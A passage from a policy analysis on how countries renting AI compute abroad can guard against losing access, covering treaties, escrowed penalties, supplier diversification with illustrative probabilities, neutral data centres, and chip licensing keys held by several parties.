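A treaty gives the receiving state a claim it can cite and, if well drafted, time to leave. That time ranges from the 24 months that Luxembourg must give Estonia to the 120 days in the Saudi draft law.

But no court can force a powerful state to keep its word. Dennis and colleagues point to foreign aid, where rich countries have long had a target of giving 0.7% of national income, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. A treaty with the host also doesn't bind the country that makes the chips. If Norway promised Kenya ten years of access, the United States could still stop Norway from keeping that promise by changing the conditions on Norway's Nvidia chips.

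Prepayment protects a customer against price rises and against being outbid by richer customers, but it gives the host the customer's money as well as control of the machines. Suppose a receiving state pays in advance for 1,000 chips for five years, at a total of about $131 million, and loses access after two. It would have paid $79 million for access it did not receive and would have to negotiate for a refund, as Iran did for years. The state would do better to reserve the capacity by contract, pay each month, and require the provider to deposit a penalty with a bank in a third country. The bank would release the money to the receiving state if access stopped for any reason other than those agreed, which would help the state pay for other chips.

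### One supplier or two

Suppose the receiving state puts the chance that a supplier cuts it off at 5% a year. (The number is only an illustration. A close ally of the host might face much less, and a country on the edge of sanctions much more.) Over five years the chance of at least one cut-off is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ ≈ 23%

If the state divides its work between two suppliers with the same risk, and the risks are independent, the chance that both cut it off at some point in the five years is:

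0.23 × 0.23 ≈ 5%

But if the only likely cause of a cut-off is a government that can stop both suppliers, the chance goes back up to 23%. Intermediate cases are more realistic. In the table, each supplier's total risk stays at 5% a year, while the share from a cause that would stop both varies.

| Share of each supplier's risk that is common to both | Chance of losing both within five years |
|---|---|
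| None | 5% |
| Half | 13% |
| Four-fifths | 19% |
| All | 23% |

A second supplier therefore helps much less than it seems to if it is under the same government as the first, or uses chips that government controls. Providers in Norway and Japan, for example, are likely to run on American hardware. The November rule gives Washington several ways to intervene. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can add countries to the list that needs licences for chips, and can impose a requirement on a particular company by informing it of a risk. The policy is also hard to predict. According to WilmerHale, the department's announcement attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, a sign of disagreement inside the government.

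An American provider and a Chinese provider using Chinese chips would be about as independent of each other as two suppliers can be. But either government might object to the other country's provider and could make exclusivity a condition of access.

Using two suppliers also makes small disruptions more likely. If the risks are independent, the state has a 40% chance of losing at least one supplier within five years, so it needs staff who can move work from one to the other. But each loss would usually remove half its capacity instead of all of it.

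### Neutral sites and shared keys

A third country could host the shared machines. Harack and colleagues discuss neutral data centres mainly as places to check compliance, but they also consider placing large amounts of working compute there. A state that puts its chips in neutral territory would lose at least some of them if it left the agreement, so its promise to stay is more believable. They suggest that states could build trust by gradually placing more chips there, in step with one another.

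With a neutral host, the sending state can no longer cut off the receiving state by switching off the power, but the host can. Harack and colleagues think that a small verification site would give its host little or no power over others, and that using several sites in different countries would reduce that power further. A site that runs a dozen countries' public services could give its host much more. Dividing the machines among several neutral hosts would limit what any one of them could demand, but there would be more buildings to guard and inspect. The sending state would also lose physical control of the chips, and keeping that control was one of its main reasons for preferring remote access to shipping them.

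Licensing keys could separate control of the chips from control of the building. A chip would work only while it had a valid electronic permit, which somebody would have to renew. Harack and colleagues describe versions in which several parties hold parts of the key and have to cooperate to issue a permit. If all of them must agree, each has a veto. Suppose each of five key holders has an independent 5% chance of refusing or being unreachable in a given year. A rule that requires all five would have a 23% chance of failing that year, while a rule that requires any three would have about a 0.1% chance.

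Shared keys would stop the sending state from disabling the chips remotely on its own, but they could not guarantee that the chips have power. They would be more useful against seizure. If the host seized the chips but could not renew the permits without the receiving state or its allies, the chips would soon stop working and the host would gain little. How soon it could get around the lock depends on the design. Harack and colleagues expect that a lock on the cabinet around the chips might be easy to bypass, while one inside the chip could be extremely difficult. Chips with such locks would take years to develop and install.

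### Giving the host something to lose

A promise of access is more believable when breaking it would hurt both sides. The Emirates has tried to create this mutual risk through investment, and its ambassador in Washington said during the war that its $1.4 trillion plan for the United States would stay on track. This may well have helped to win the July terms, but it didn't remove the deadline. A country like Malawi can't invest on that scale. It could instead join its neighbours in a single contract that let all of them stop paying if the host cut off one member without an agreed reason. The host would then risk losing the whole region's business over a quarrel with one government, provided that the neighbours were willing to stop paying.

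A receiving state can also limit the harm from losing access. The health ministry's model fits comfortably on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the ministry keeps a copy at home and owns a few chips to run it on, doctors can keep using it after a cut-off, although the ministry could not easily train the next version. A second copy in another country would protect against the danger that Amazon's customers in the Emirates faced.
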